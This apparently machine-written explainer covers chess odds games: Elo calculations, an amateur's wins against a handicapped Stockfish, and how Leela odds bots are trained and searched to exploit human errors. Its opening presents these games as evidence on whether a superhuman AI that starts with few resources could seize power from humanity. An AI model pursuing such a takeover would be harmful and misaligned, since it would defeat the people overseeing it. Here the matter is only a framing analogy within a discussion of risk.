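# Chess odds and other handicap games as evidence on intelligence against material advantage

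## Odds games, ratings and the question they are used to answer

Odds chess is chess in which the stronger player starts with an agreed disadvantage, usually a missing piece or less time to think. The stronger player is called the odds giver and the opponent the odds receiver. For centuries people played this way to make games between unequal players worth playing. More recently, people have used the results as evidence in arguments about which side wins a conflict when one is far cleverer and the other has far more to fight with.

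That argument is mostly about artificial intelligence. Some forecasters expect that AI systems much more capable than people could take power from them. Such a system would probably begin with very little, since people own the armies, the power stations and the computers it runs on. How reassuring this is depends on how far skill can make up for a bad start. In chess, anyone can set the size of the disadvantage exactly and count the results.

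Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, where the amateur should expect to lose whatever the details. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal answered that an amateur can beat even a superhuman chess program that starts without its queen, as titotal had done. The LessWrong post *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* uses the same kind of game for the opposite purpose, recommending that anyone who thinks "structural advantages" usually trump intelligence in a conflict play against a program adapted to missing pieces.

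### Odds and material

Players call a side's pieces its material, and they often count a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. The king has no point value because losing it ends the game. A full set comes to 39 points, so a player who gives queen odds starts with 30 points and the receiver has 30% more material.

The usual piece values are a crude measure of odds. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, a match report from the project behind the chess program Leela Chess Zero, treats them as endgame values that do not fit the starting position. If the pawn in front of the king's bishop counts as 1, the report's estimates for pieces missing from the first move are about 3 for a knight, 3.5 for a bishop, 4 or slightly more for a rook and 8 for a queen. The rook loses the most value in these estimates because it starts the game shut in a corner behind its own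 pawns.

Odds need not involve a piece. The stronger player may take one minute on the clock against the opponent's five, or agree to count a draw as a loss. In "pawn and move", which was popular in the nineteenth century, the stronger player gave up a pawn and let the opponent move first.

Odds-giving was at its height in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, when chess was largely a gambling game and a master had to offer a head start to find anyone willing to bet. François-André Philidor, the leading player of the eighteenth century, gave odds in the great majority of his games. Howard Staunton's *Chess-Player's Companion* of 1849 devoted just over 300 of its 510 pages to odds games. The handicaps also served as the first rating system, in which a "rook player" was someone who needed a rook's start against a master. The practice declined after chess clocks offered a simpler handicap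 and analysts came to judge every position on the assumption that both sides would play the best moves. On that assumption, a game that starts a rook down is already decided, so few people cared to study it. Computers revived the practice because even the strongest humans now need a head start against them.

### Ratings, titles and time controls

Modern players measure strength with the Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. The number means nothing by itself. Only the difference between two ratings matters, and it predicts the average score between the players, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth ½. If d is the opponent's rating minus the player's own, then

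expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

Players with equal ratings should each score 0.5. A player rated 200 points above the opponent should score 0.76, and each additional 400 points of difference multiplies the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's by ten.

The world chess federation, FIDE, keeps the official ratings for over-the-board play and awards the titles that appear in reports of odds matches. A FIDE Master (FM) has reached a rating of 2,300, an International Master (IM) 2,400 and a Grandmaster (GM) 2,500. The IM and GM titles also require strong results in several tournaments. The highest rating any human has held is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882.

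A time control is the thinking time each player gets. The notation 3+2 means three minutes plus two seconds per move, or five minutes in total over 60 moves. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* sorts games into bullet (up to 3 minutes), blitz (up to 8), rapid (up to 25) and classical (longer than that). Official classical play is slower. For a 60-move game, FIDE (2023) requires at least 120 minutes per player if either is rated 2,400 or higher, and at least 60 minutes even if both are rated below 1,800. A 90+30 control gives each player exactly 120 minutes over 60 moves.

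Most odds games against computers are played on the website Lichess. Lichess' *Chess rating systems* explains that the site calculates ratings with Glicko-2, a different formula from FIDE's, and starts every newcomer at 1,500. Lichess ratings are often higher than FIDE ratings, but subtracting a fixed number doesn't convert one to the other, because each is based on results within a separate pool of players. Lichess also keeps a separate rating for each speed of play. titotal, for example, was rated 1,200 at blitz and 1,600 at rapid.

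### Two worked examples

titotal put his own strength at about 1,100 on the FIDE scale and that of Stockfish 14, then a recent version of the leading chess program, at 3,549. The difference is 2,449 points. Dividing by 400 gives 6.12, and 10 to the power 6.12 is about 1.3 million, so the formula predicts that he would score one point in 1.3 million games with equal material. (A draw is half a point, so this could equally mean two draws and no wins.)

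The formula can also be used to calculate a rating from a score. In November 2025, a version of Leela Chess Zero that plays without a rook played masters and strong club players in Jerusalem, with the humans at a classical time control. Its opponents' FIDE ratings averaged 2,166. It won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, so it scored 22 points to the humans' 9, a ratio of 2.44. The base-10 logarithm of 2.44 is 0.388, and 400 times that is 155. Adding 155 to 2,166 gives the program's performance rating, 2,321. This is the rating at which a player would have been expected to get that score against those opponents. FIDE uses a printed table instead, in which a score of 71% corresponds to a difference of 158 points, which gives 2,324.

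A performance rating earned at odds also estimates the break-even rating, the strength a human needs to score half the points against the program when it starts without that piece. With only 31 games, ordinary luck could have moved the estimate by a hundred points or more in either direction.

### Why the figure of 1 in 1.3 million means little

The second example interpolates among results that people actually produced. The first extrapolates far beyond any.

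*Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* (Friedel, 2025) gives some evidence on moderately large rating gaps. It reports figures from the chess statistician Jeff Sonas on 199 games, played between January 2022 and April 2023, in which a player rated between 2,600 and 2,799 faced someone below 2,000, so every gap exceeded 600 points. The favourites scored 192 points, or 96.5%. If the typical gap was 700, the formula would predict three or four points in total for the weaker players, who scored seven. FIDE's table is further off, since it treats any gap above 735 points as a certain win. FIDE itself limits its use of predictions for such large gaps. For players below 2,650, it counts any gap above 400 points as 400, and its *Table of changes R&B Rating Regulations* (2024) excludes some rapid and blitz games from rating when the gap is 600 or more.

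At a gap of 2,449 points, the prediction depends almost entirely on the choice of curve. Elo built his original table from the normal distribution, or bell curve, and FIDE still uses it. The formula above comes from the logistic distribution, which has fatter tails. At a gap of 200 points, both give the stronger player 76%. At 2,449, the logistic curve gives the amateur one point in 1.3 million games, and the bell curve gives less than one point in a hundred quadrillion games. No one could play enough games to test which is more accurate. The human data suggest that underdogs do better than predicted, but this may not hold against a program, which does not get tired or bored. titotal guessed that his real chance was lower than the formula's, and about the same as his chance of stumbling on a bug.

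The ratings used in the calculation are also unreliable. titotal's figure of 1,100 came from an online converter and is on an older scale. FIDE's *New rating regulations come into force* (2024) announced a one-time increase for players rated between 1,000 and 2,000 and a new floor of 1,400, so the current list contains no rating of 1,100.

A deeper problem with the engine's rating is that few games exist to show how it compares with human ratings. titotal gave no source for the figure of 3,549, though it is close to at least one published list. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-12* (2022), which Swedish testers compile, put Stockfish 15 at 3,574, 17 points ahead of Stockfish 14, which implies 3,557 for the older version. CCRL (2026), another group of testers, rated Stockfish 17.1 at 3,792 in its blitz list of May 2026, based on almost two million games among 2,782 programs. All of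 these games are between programs, and the formula uses only rating differences. The testers could therefore add 300 points to every engine's rating, or subtract 300, and the predictions for games between engines would stay the same while the comparison with humans changed.

People who work on engines have tried to relate engine ratings to human ones. A contributor to the TalkChess forum, in *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?*, noted that the two lists differ by perhaps 200 to 250 points for most engines of roughly strong-amateur level, and suspected that the human rating lay somewhere in between. On the same forum, Laskos (2019), in *CCRL scaling versus human player*, offered a rule of thumb that 100 CCRL points correspond to only about 70 FIDE points, so the two scales differ in spacing as well as in zero point. The grandmaster and engine developer Larry Kaufman, in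 *Humanized Engine Rating List*, had engines play 200-game matches against a deliberately slowed Leela network, which he chose as a stand-in for a top human because it too makes occasional tactical blunders in fast games. These are sensible estimates by experienced people, but they don't replace games against humans.

Odds games avoid part of the difficulty. The 2,321 rating from Jerusalem is on the human scale, because the opponents were humans with FIDE ratings who won often enough for the rating formula to work. But it measures the program's strength without a rook, and nobody can convert it into a rating for the program with all its pieces unless they already know how many rating points the rook is worth.

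### How an engine chooses a move

A chess engine is a program that plays chess. It searches by trying out moves, replies and replies to those replies, and it evaluates each position it reaches by giving it a number for how good it is.

The classic way to combine the two is minimax. Suppose the engine has two candidate moves. After the first, most of the opponent's replies lose a rook, but one that is very hard to find wins a pawn. After the second, every reply leaves the engine a third of a pawn ahead. Minimax scores each move by the best reply to it, so the first is worth minus one pawn and the second plus a third, and the engine plays the second. The score does not include how hard the best reply is for a person to find. Minimax assumes best play, the same assumption that once made odds games look pointless to human analysts.

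The number of possible move sequences grows quickly with search depth. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, there are about 650 billion sequences of four moves by each side. Engines search fewer of them by pruning. Once an engine finds one reply that refutes a move, it doesn't need to examine the other replies. Stockfish's developers report that version 18 can examine more than 500 million positions (or nodes) a second on the best hardware.

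A neural network, a mathematical function whose many parameters are set by training on examples, evaluates the position at the end of each line of search. Stockfish's network is small and fast. Its developers trained the version in Stockfish 19, released in 2026, on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a strong Leela Chess Zero network. Leela uses a much larger network and evaluates far fewer positions. The network in Kaufman's test evaluated only about ten a second on an ordinary processor.

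Chess engines now reliably beat humans when both sides start with equal material. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Stockfish's developers now describe it as stronger than any human even on old or low-end hardware, which few, if any, grandmasters would dispute. Engines are still improving. In the developers' tests, Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 Elo points on Stockfish 18, which means an expected score of up to about 56% against it. Humans could not detect this improvement from the results of normal games, because they already lost nearly all of them.

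### What counts as intelligence and what as resources

When odds games are compared with a wider conflict, intelligence means skill at choosing moves, as measured by rating, and resources are the pieces on the board and the time on the clock. For a human, an extra hour is clearly a resource. But an engine with more time or a faster machine examines more positions and chooses better moves, so its hardware could count as either intelligence or resources. Pieces are the simpler case, because removing a knight doesn't change the program that chooses the moves.

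In an odds match, the engine plays without a chosen piece, and the aim is to find the human rating at which the scores come out level. If a master rated 2,300 breaks even against an engine playing without a rook, then the rook offsets the whole difference in skill between them. This equivalence between skill and material depends on the engine and the speed of play as well as on the human.

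## Why an ordinary chess engine plays badly when a queen down

titotal ran his experiment on Lichess. He opened the site's board editor, took pieces off Stockfish's side and played on from there against the strongest computer opponent on offer, which he describes as full-strength Stockfish 14 with one second of thinking time per move. He mentions no time limit for himself. He wanted to know how large a handicap an amateur of about 1,100 would need in order to win.

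At queen odds he won nine games out of ten, including the first three, and lost the other after blundering his own queen. He also won easily against the site's analysis board, which searches deeper. He reported four games at two-bishop odds, which went loss, win, loss, win. A missing rook was far harder to exploit. He lost about 20 games in a row before he drew one, and needed about 30 more before he won. He lost the few games he tried at knight odds.

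He left nothing undefended, checked every move for forks (attacks on two pieces at once) and avoided complicated tactics. He also traded pieces whenever he could, because equal trades increase the relative size of a lead. If both sides lose all their bishops and knights at queen odds, his lead in material grows from 30% to 50% (27 points against 18), and Stockfish has fewer pieces left for tactics. Stockfish still often caught him in tactics, winning pawns and sometimes whole pieces, but it never won back enough material before the trades left him with an extra queen on a nearly empty board.

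### What the scores imply

titotal converted his results into an "equivalent Elo", the rating a player would need to get the same score against Stockfish with all the pieces on the board. The table compares his figures with the ones the rating formula gives. The last column shows how far luck alone could have moved each figure, at the usual 95% level.

| Stockfish plays without | titotal's result | His equivalent Elo | Formula | Range allowing for luck |
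|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 9 wins, 1 loss | 3,900 | 3,930 | 3,590 to 4,590 |
| Two bishops | 2 wins, 2 losses | 3,549 | 3,549 | 3,090 to 4,000 |
| Rook | 1 win in about 50 | 2,750 | 2,870 | 2,230 to 3,180 |

His rook figure of 2,750 is a mistake, because it fits a score of 1%. A score of 2% corresponds to a gap of 676 points, which puts the equivalent rating at about 2,870. Counting the draw as half a point raises his score to 3% and the equivalent rating to about 2,945. The correction is small compared with the uncertainty from having so few games.

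All these figures also depend on Stockfish's rating of 3,549, which nobody has reliably calibrated against human ratings. The same problem affects titotal's claim that a rook improved his odds of winning by four orders of magnitude and a queen by seven, because it starts from the 1 in 1.3 million figure.

The break-even rating is more useful here because it needs only the human's rating. If a player rated 1,100 scores 2% at rook odds, the formula gives Stockfish without a rook a break-even rating of about 1,780. The version of Leela that played without a rook in Jerusalem had a performance rating of 2,321 against opponents with plenty of time to think. This suggests a large difference between the two engines at the same odds, though titotal's converted rating is too rough to measure it.

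### Why the rook helped less than the bishops

By the usual count, a rook is worth 5 points and two bishops are worth 6, so titotal expected the two handicaps to be similar. He attributed the difference to the rook starting in the corner behind pawns, which makes it most useful late in the game, when the board has opened up. During the opening he was in effect playing Stockfish with equal material, and by the time he could use his extra rook, Stockfish had usually won back most of the lead.

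He gave an example from a game in which he was still ahead by a pawn and had a rook against a knight. His rook was under threat, and he noticed that two of its retreats would let the knight fork it and his king. He avoided both squares but missed the only retreat that would have kept his advantage. Stockfish gave check with the knight, which drove his king to a square where a bishop could fork the king and rook.

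The piece values in the Jerusalem match report support this. They put two bishops at about 7 pawns at the start of the game, much closer to a queen than to a rook. titotal's results follow the same order, but with only four games at two-bishop odds, that could easily be chance.

### Minimax gives no reason to set a trap

Readers of the post soon objected that Stockfish was the wrong engine for the experiment, mainly because it relies on minimax. Minimax depends on what *Minibal* (2026), a paper on game-playing programs, calls "the assumption of optimal play by both sides". That assumption works well against another engine but very badly against titotal.

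An engine's assumption that its opponent will find the best replies hurts its play most when the position is already lost. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016), Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that the minimax value of any chess position is a win, a draw or a loss with best play. A side that starts without its queen is almost certainly lost, so all of its opening moves have the same value and strict minimax gives no reason to prefer one over another. Stockfish cannot search to the end of the game, so it compares numerical evaluations instead and plays the move that leaves it least far behind after the best replies. Against an amateur, being 8 pawns down is hardly worse than being 7.5 down, and it matters much more whether the amateur will find the next ten moves difficult.

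According to one reader, when Stockfish is losing an endgame, its king often runs away from the action, because that delays checkmate the longest against perfect play. The win then becomes easy even for a human who has no idea how to force it, because the king is no longer there to defend.

Stockfish still punishes mistakes, as when titotal lost a rook to a fork. Its search finds a fork once one is available. But when it chooses between two positions, it doesn't consider how likely a human is to go wrong in each.

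There is good evidence that people blunder far more often in some positions than in others. Anderson and colleagues studied endgames with six or fewer pieces, which computers have solved completely, so any move that worsens the result is definitely a blunder. They had 24.6 million such positions from three-minute online games between amateurs and 880,000 from international tournaments. The difficulty of the position predicted blunders much better than the player's rating or the time left on the clock. One simple measure of difficulty was the number of losing moves available, and people played a losing move more often when there were more of them. When only one move preserved the result, players missed it more often as the number of alternatives grew.

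These were mostly fast games with few pieces left, so the numbers don't carry over directly to a queen-odds opening. But they do suggest that an engine could gain a lot by steering towards difficult positions. Anderson and colleagues mention a simple form of this called speculative play, in which a player choosing between two moves that both lead to a draw picks the one that gives the opponent more chances to lose.

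### A worked example

Suppose an engine is a queen down and has two plans. With the quiet plan it stays 7 pawns behind after best play, and the game lasts another 40 moves. On each of them the opponent has a 1% chance of an error serious enough to turn the game. With the sharp plan the engine falls 9 pawns behind after best play, but the game lasts 20 moves and the chance of a serious error is 5% on each. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

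quiet plan: 1 − 0.99^40 = 33%

sharp plan: 1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

Minimax compares minus 7 with minus 9 and picks the quiet plan. Exploitative play compares 33% with 64% and picks the sharp one.

One error by the opponent may not be enough to make up for a missing queen. If the engine needs two, its chances are 6% with the quiet plan and 26% with the sharp one. That makes the sharp plan more than four times as good, up from about twice as good when one error was enough. The further behind the engine starts, the more it hurts its chances by ignoring how often its opponent makes mistakes.

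The sharp plan is better only if the opponent makes a serious error on more than about 2% of moves. An opponent who errs on only 1% of moves even in the sharp plan will make at least one serious error 18% of the time, so the engine should choose the quiet plan. Against a perfect opponent both plans lose, so the engine gives up nothing by trying the sharp one, whereas with equal material it could be giving up a draw.

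### No model of the opponent

To choose between the two plans, the engine needs an estimate of how often this opponent makes mistakes. Stockfish 14 had no such estimate. It did not use titotal's rating of 1,100 in its calculations, and it would have played the same way against a world champion.

According to Stockfish's FAQ, the developers convert the engine's evaluations into chances of winning using games in which Stockfish plays an equally strong copy of itself, with about a minute per side. The FAQ adds that a negative evaluation could still lead to a win against a weak opponent. So an evaluation of minus 8 means the game is hopeless against another Stockfish, but it doesn't measure the chances against an amateur.

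Strong human players often adjust to their opponents. In the TalkChess thread *Stockfish no longer has contempt*, a contributor wrote that players at weekend tournaments often pass over the technically correct move for one that puts a weaker opponent under more pressure, and that Carlsen does this even against very strong players. (Stockfish's developers had removed contempt, a setting that makes an engine assume its opponent is weaker.) titotal suspected that a grandmaster might do better than Stockfish against him at rook odds, by picking traps he was likely to fall into.

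One of his readers pointed to the grandmaster Aman Hambleton, who gave up his queen for a pawn in the first few moves of every game and still reached a rating of 2,100 on Chess.com. He did it by complicating the position, refusing trades and letting his opponents run short of time. This is easier than real queen odds because he got a pawn, usually exposed the enemy king, and faced opponents who had little time. Still, it suggests that an experienced human a queen down can beat players well above titotal's level.

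Few engine developers had much reason to work on play at large odds. In *Human odds games*, another TalkChess thread, Uri Blass wrote that engines are not designed to find the best practical chances against humans at big odds, and he dismissed Stockfish as irrelevant to the question. He also guessed that an engine rated 1,450 would be easier to beat at queen odds than a human with the same rating. If he is right, ratings from games with equal material are poor predictors of how well a player gives odds.

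Playing to exploit an opponent is also risky. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, a blog post on Lichess, illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. Someone who chooses at random, playing each option a third of the time, breaks even on average, even against an opponent who always plays rock. Always playing paper beats that opponent but loses to anyone who notices and switches to scissors. In chess, a player who sets a trap usually ends up worse off if a strong opponent sees through it.

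Exploiting a weak opponent sometimes means taking fewer risks. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) describes Obscuro, a program for Fog of War chess, a variant in which players cannot see most of the opponent's pieces. In one position, Obscuro had a tactic that would win immediately at least half the time against any opponent but leave it three points of material down if it failed. The tactic was probably the best choice against a perfect opponent, but according to the paper, a slow endgame would probably have beaten a much weaker one with less risk. Obscuro does not model its opponent, so it would gamble against both. Stockfish, by contrast, plays too safely when it is a queen down.

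### Unfamiliar starting positions

The readers also objected that Stockfish's developers had never tuned its evaluation for queen odds. They accept a change only if it passes tests in which versions of the engine play each other, and both sides start those games with all their pieces. Legal moves can produce a board with every piece in place except one queen, but competent players would never play them. titotal, however, could play more or less as usual at queen odds.

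Engines examine positions with a missing queen all the time, because their searches include bad moves, but they only have to evaluate those positions well enough to avoid them. Recognising that a position is bad takes less precision than choosing the best move in it.

The size of the handicap may also matter less than which piece is missing. The Leela Chess Zero developers (Lc0, 2023) reported that an early version set to expect a weaker opponent still played reasonably without a rook and a knight, but poorly without bishops. They gave no scores, and Leela is a different engine from Stockfish. If Stockfish has a similar weakness, it may have helped titotal at two-bishop odds.

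A later experiment with Leela helps to separate the effect of unfamiliar positions from the effect of assuming best play. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, measured how often Leela beat a fixed opponent at queen odds as Leela examined more nodes per move. With its standard search, Leela won 23% of games at 100 nodes and 35% at 800, but only 25% at 20,000. By then Leela's developers had trained a network specially for queen odds, so unfamiliar positions probably don't explain the drop. Joshi attributes it to the longer search, which makes Leela play more like an ordinary engine. As the search gets longer, it gives less weight to the opponent's weaker replies and concentrates on the best one. This fits with titotal's experience that a deeper search did not save Stockfish.

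### Positions that Stockfish misjudges

Stockfish also makes errors unrelated to odds. The LessWrong post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives an example in which White has extra pieces but no way to use them. A beginner can see that Black will draw by shuffling the king back and forth, but Stockfish evaluates the position as clearly winning for White. It corrects the evaluation only when its search gets far enough ahead to reach the fifty-move rule, which allows a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

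Players call such a defensive position a fortress. The post's author once spent hours with a friend on a puzzle in which the opponent could reach a fortress after about ten moves. They concluded that the puzzle was a draw, but Stockfish did not evaluate it as one until they played through the moves it suggested.

Fortresses occasionally decide games between top engines too. The Spectator's *Man and machine* describes a game from April 2025, in a match Stockfish won overall, in which Leela gave up its queen to set up a fortress. Stockfish manoeuvred for more than 30 moves and then sacrificed a rook, but failed to break through. The LessWrong post claims that Leela does no better than Stockfish on positions of this kind, which may be true of its examples but was not true in this game.

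A commenter on the post said the developers have largely left the problem alone because fortresses are rare and code to detect them has not added enough strength in test games to justify the extra complexity. The author argues that the weakness makes little practical difference, since Stockfish easily beats every human anyway.

Misjudging fortresses matters little when an engine plays a human with equal material, because the human almost never survives long enough to build one. It could matter more at large odds, since a fortress is one of the few ways for the side with less material to draw. An engine that evaluates a fortress as lost has no reason to aim for one.

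### What the experiment still supports

titotal's basic claim holds up. A player with nothing but a king cannot win however skilled it is, and anyone who knows the standard checkmates will beat it. With equal material, Stockfish beats an amateur practically every time. Somewhere in between there must be a handicap at which the two score equally, and the same reasoning applies to any engine, however good.

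For titotal and Stockfish 14, that handicap seems to be around two bishops. The objections all suggest that a better odds giver could concede more to the same player, and engines built to give odds have since beaten much stronger players while playing without a queen. His games therefore give a rough minimum for the material deficit that skill can overcome against a player rated about 1,100. They don't show the maximum, because Stockfish did not choose its moves to draw him into mistakes.

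## How engines are built to win from a lost position

In 2023 the volunteers who develop Leela Chess Zero began adapting it to play without some of its pieces. Larry Kaufman joined them early and runs the resulting programs, the Leela odds bots, on his home computers. Kaufman reports in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that the bots passed a million games on Lichess in December 2025, about 700,000 of them at queen odds. The developers started with a contempt setting, then trained networks on odds games, and later changed the search itself. Each step made the engine's assumptions about how its opponent would play more realistic.

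### Contempt

Two positions can both be worth half a point on average and still be very different to play. Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) contrasts a game that Leela evaluated as a dead draw from early on with a different kind of draw. An engine that stores only the expected score can't distinguish such positions, so since 2019 Leela's network has given separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss.

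The contempt feature that Lc0 added in 2023 adjusts these probabilities for an assumed difference in rating. In *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler*, the grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that the user tells Leela the opponent is rated, say, 400 points lower and asks for the opening moves that give the best winning chances against such a player.

The adjustment is largest in positions where both sides could still win. On the TalkChess forum, Ajedrecista, in *WDL contempt of Lc0 is inversely proportional to (drawelo)^2*, gives its size as

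{2 / [ln(1/W − 1) + ln(1/L − 1)]}²

where W and L are the probabilities of a win and a loss. If both are 5%, this comes to 0.12. If both are 30%, it comes to 1.39, about twelve times as much. The blog ChessEngineLab uses the formula as a measure of sharpness, meaning how easily either side could spoil the position.

A simpler model, which another contributor to the TalkChess thread traced to the rating program BayesElo, is enough to show the effect on the choice of moves. Let b be the engine's advantage in rating points and e a number that is higher for more drawish positions. Then

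W = 1 / (1 + 10^((e − b)/400))

L = 1 / (1 + 10^((e + b)/400))

Suppose the engine can either trade pieces and reach a quiet position, or keep them on and accept a slightly worse one. Adding 250 points to b changes the numbers as follows.

| | Win / draw / loss, equal players | Expected score | Win / draw / loss, opponent 250 points weaker | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade pieces | 5 / 90 / 5 | 50% | 18 / 81 / 1 | 58% |
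| Keep the tension | 25 / 40 / 35 | 45% | 58 / 30 / 11 | 74% |

Against a weaker opponent, the engine should keep pieces on the board even when trading them would give it an objectively better position and would be the right choice against an equal. Most exchanges lead to positions where neither player has much chance to go wrong, and a rating advantage helps little there.

The developers first suggested a gap of 250 rating points for knight odds, with players rated about 2,700 as the baseline. By early 2024 the public knight-odds bot assumed a gap of 450 and a baseline of 3,300, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*. The increase is smaller than it looks because the same gap changes the evaluations less when the baseline is higher, as Leela Chess Zero's *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* (2024) points out.

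Contempt adjusted the network's evaluations of positions but not its policy, a second output that gives each legal move a probability and so determines which moves the search examines first. The policy still favoured moves that make sense against an equal opponent. The developers therefore advised users to let the search run for at least 10,000 nodes, so that the adjusted evaluations had time to override the policy.

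The results also got worse as more pieces were removed. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) explains a problem with missing bishops that the developers had noticed from the start. The network evaluated positions as if the bishops were still there and neglected the pawn weaknesses that their absence created. The best contempt settings for large odds were also much the same as those for knight odds, and the developers concluded that contempt mainly helped by producing sensible openings and avoiding forced exchanges, whatever the handicap. Contempt accounted for the opponent being weaker, but it did not model which mistakes a weaker player makes.

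### Networks that imitate people

An engine could learn about human mistakes from practice games, but it would need hundreds of thousands of them, against an opponent that errs the way people do. An ordinary engine with a shallow search is a poor substitute for such an opponent. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) tested how well engines predict human moves on Lichess. Limiting how far ahead Stockfish searched made it weaker, but did not make its moves more like a weak player's. The strongest version of Stockfish best predicted the moves of players at almost every level, including weak ones. Leela did better than the shallow versions of Stockfish, but it predicted players of all levels about equally well, so it did not match any particular strength of play either.

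Maia has the same kind of network as Leela but learned from human games instead of games against itself. For each position in the human games, training adjusts the network to give a higher probability to the move the person played, good or bad. When it plays, Maia takes its move straight from the policy, without a search that could correct mistakes a human would have made.

The researchers trained nine versions of Maia, each on games from a different band of Lichess ratings between 1,100 and 1,900. They tested each version on 10,000 games from every band, or about 500,000 positions per band, leaving out the opening moves and any move made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. Each version predicted best for players near the rating it had learned from. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* reports that Maia could often predict even terrible blunders, including the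 exact move more than a quarter of the time when a player gave away a queen. Later models from Maia Chess cover ratings from 600 to 2,600.

### Training on odds games

The Leela developers trained networks for odds games against engines that emulate strong human play. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes the first of these networks, which was built for knight odds. Marcogio9 took an existing Leela network and continued its training on games in which Leela, using contempt and missing a knight, played a human-like engine.

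That announcement doesn't name the human-like engine, but the engines used for queen odds are better documented. In *LeelaQueenOdds*, notune used Maia 1900 to generate the training games and a network called Maia 2200 to test the result. Another developer, CallOn84, supplied Maia 2200, which is not one of the nine original Maia versions. Kaufman lists two other opponents, Elite 1 and Elite 2, and says that project members later trained their own human-like networks.

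In these games, White is always the strong player with missing pieces and Black is always the imitation human. Kolby Mcgowan, who trains networks for the project, explained in the same TalkChess thread that the network learns to give odds with one colour and to play like a human with the other. When the search reaches a position with Black to move, the policy therefore gives priority to the replies a person would probably choose, which contempt could not do.

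The evaluations also change, because they now reflect how games against such opponents end. notune's network rates the starting position without White's queen as exactly equal. That may be about right as a forecast of the score against the opponents it trained against, but it is badly wrong against perfect play, and notune warns people not to use the network for ordinary chess.

Fine-tuning needs far fewer games than training a chess network from scratch. Kaufman says each network takes 100,000 to 500,000 games, many of which he ran himself. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program whose design Leela copies, played 44 million games against itself. Kaufman says fine-tuning takes fewer games because the developers start from a strong network. He thinks starting from scratch would take millions of games but might eventually produce something better.

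He also considers the new networks much stronger than Leela with contempt alone. They made contempt unnecessary and needed fewer nodes to find a reasonable move. They improved most in games with several pieces missing, where the older networks had struggled. Leela Chess Zero could soon offer dozens of handicaps.

A network trained with the bot always playing White models strong play from White and human play from Black. These roles are reversed when the bot plays Black, so the program swaps the colours before each evaluation. Even so, Kaufman (2025), in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, cites a survey of blitz games in which the queen-odds bot was 160 rating points weaker as Black. He attributes this to the training, though the loss of the first move must explain part of the difference.

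### Search-contempt

Leela's normal search limits the usefulness of a network that predicts human replies, because it replaces those replies with better ones.

The search proceeds in small steps called visits. On each visit it starts from the current position, follows a line of moves until it reaches a position it has not yet examined, evaluates that position and adds the result to the averages of all the moves along the line. Each visit usually adds one node. At every position s on the way, the search follows the move a that has the highest value of

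Q(s,a) + c × P(s,a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average evaluation found so far after that move, from the point of view of the player who makes it. P(s,a) is the move's probability under the policy. N(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, and N(s) is the total for all moves in the position. The constant c controls how much the search explores. At first, the search mostly tries moves with a high policy probability. As it tries a move more often, the second term shrinks and the choice depends more on the average evaluation.

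Leela applies the same rule to both players. In a short search, the opponent's replies stay close to the human-like policy. In a long one, nearly all the visits go to the strongest reply, so the average approaches the minimax value. The developers therefore used to limit the search to about 800 nodes a move at queen odds, 10,000 at rook odds and 20,000 at knight odds. Higher limits make sense at smaller odds, because someone who can give the bot a close game at knight odds is a strong player who overlooks less, and a deeper search still describes that person's replies fairly well.

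Search-contempt, which Joshi devised and the bots have used since February 2025, removes the need for such a tight limit. The engine's own moves still follow the formula above. So do the opponent's replies until a position with the opponent to move has received a set number of visits, called N_scl. The search then records how many of those visits went to each reply, written N_scl(s,a). On every later visit it picks a reply at random in the same proportions:

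probability of reply a = N_scl(s,a) / N_scl

These proportions stay fixed no matter how good or bad a reply proves to be. The engine can keep improving its own play after each reply, while the simulated opponent continues to make the same shallow mistakes.

Suppose N_scl is 40 and the engine is considering a trap. The natural reply falls into it and gives the engine an expected score of 0.9. A less obvious reply refutes it and leaves the engine with 0.1. Of the first 40 visits, 28 go to the natural reply and 12 to the refutation. With the proportions frozen, the trap is worth

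28/40 × 0.9 + 12/40 × 0.1 = 0.66

and it stays at about that value however long the search runs. In an ordinary search, almost all of the next few thousand visits would go to the refutation. The value of the trap would fall towards 0.1, and the engine would switch to any quiet move worth 0.2.

If N_scl is infinite, the search never freezes the replies, so the method is identical to ordinary search. The program's default of one billion has the same effect in practice. When N_scl is very small, the simulated opponent plays almost entirely on first impressions. The notes to Joshi's code, amjshl's *Search-contempt implementation of Leela Chess Zero*, suggest treating N_scl as the number of nodes the opponent searches, and so raising it for stronger opponents. For queen odds, notune recommends settings that assume the opponent searches far fewer nodes than the bot. When the bot has White, N_scl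 is 40 and the bot's own search is limited to 15,000 nodes. When it has Black, the figures are 32 and 12,000.

### What more computation did at queen odds

Joshi also tested search-contempt at queen odds, against the same fixed opponent that ordinary search faced in the results given earlier. The figures are percentages of games won.

| Nodes per move | Ordinary search | Search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
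| 100 | 23.43% | 36.76% |
| 800 | 35.25% | 57.81% |
| 20,000 | 25.40% | 81.73% |

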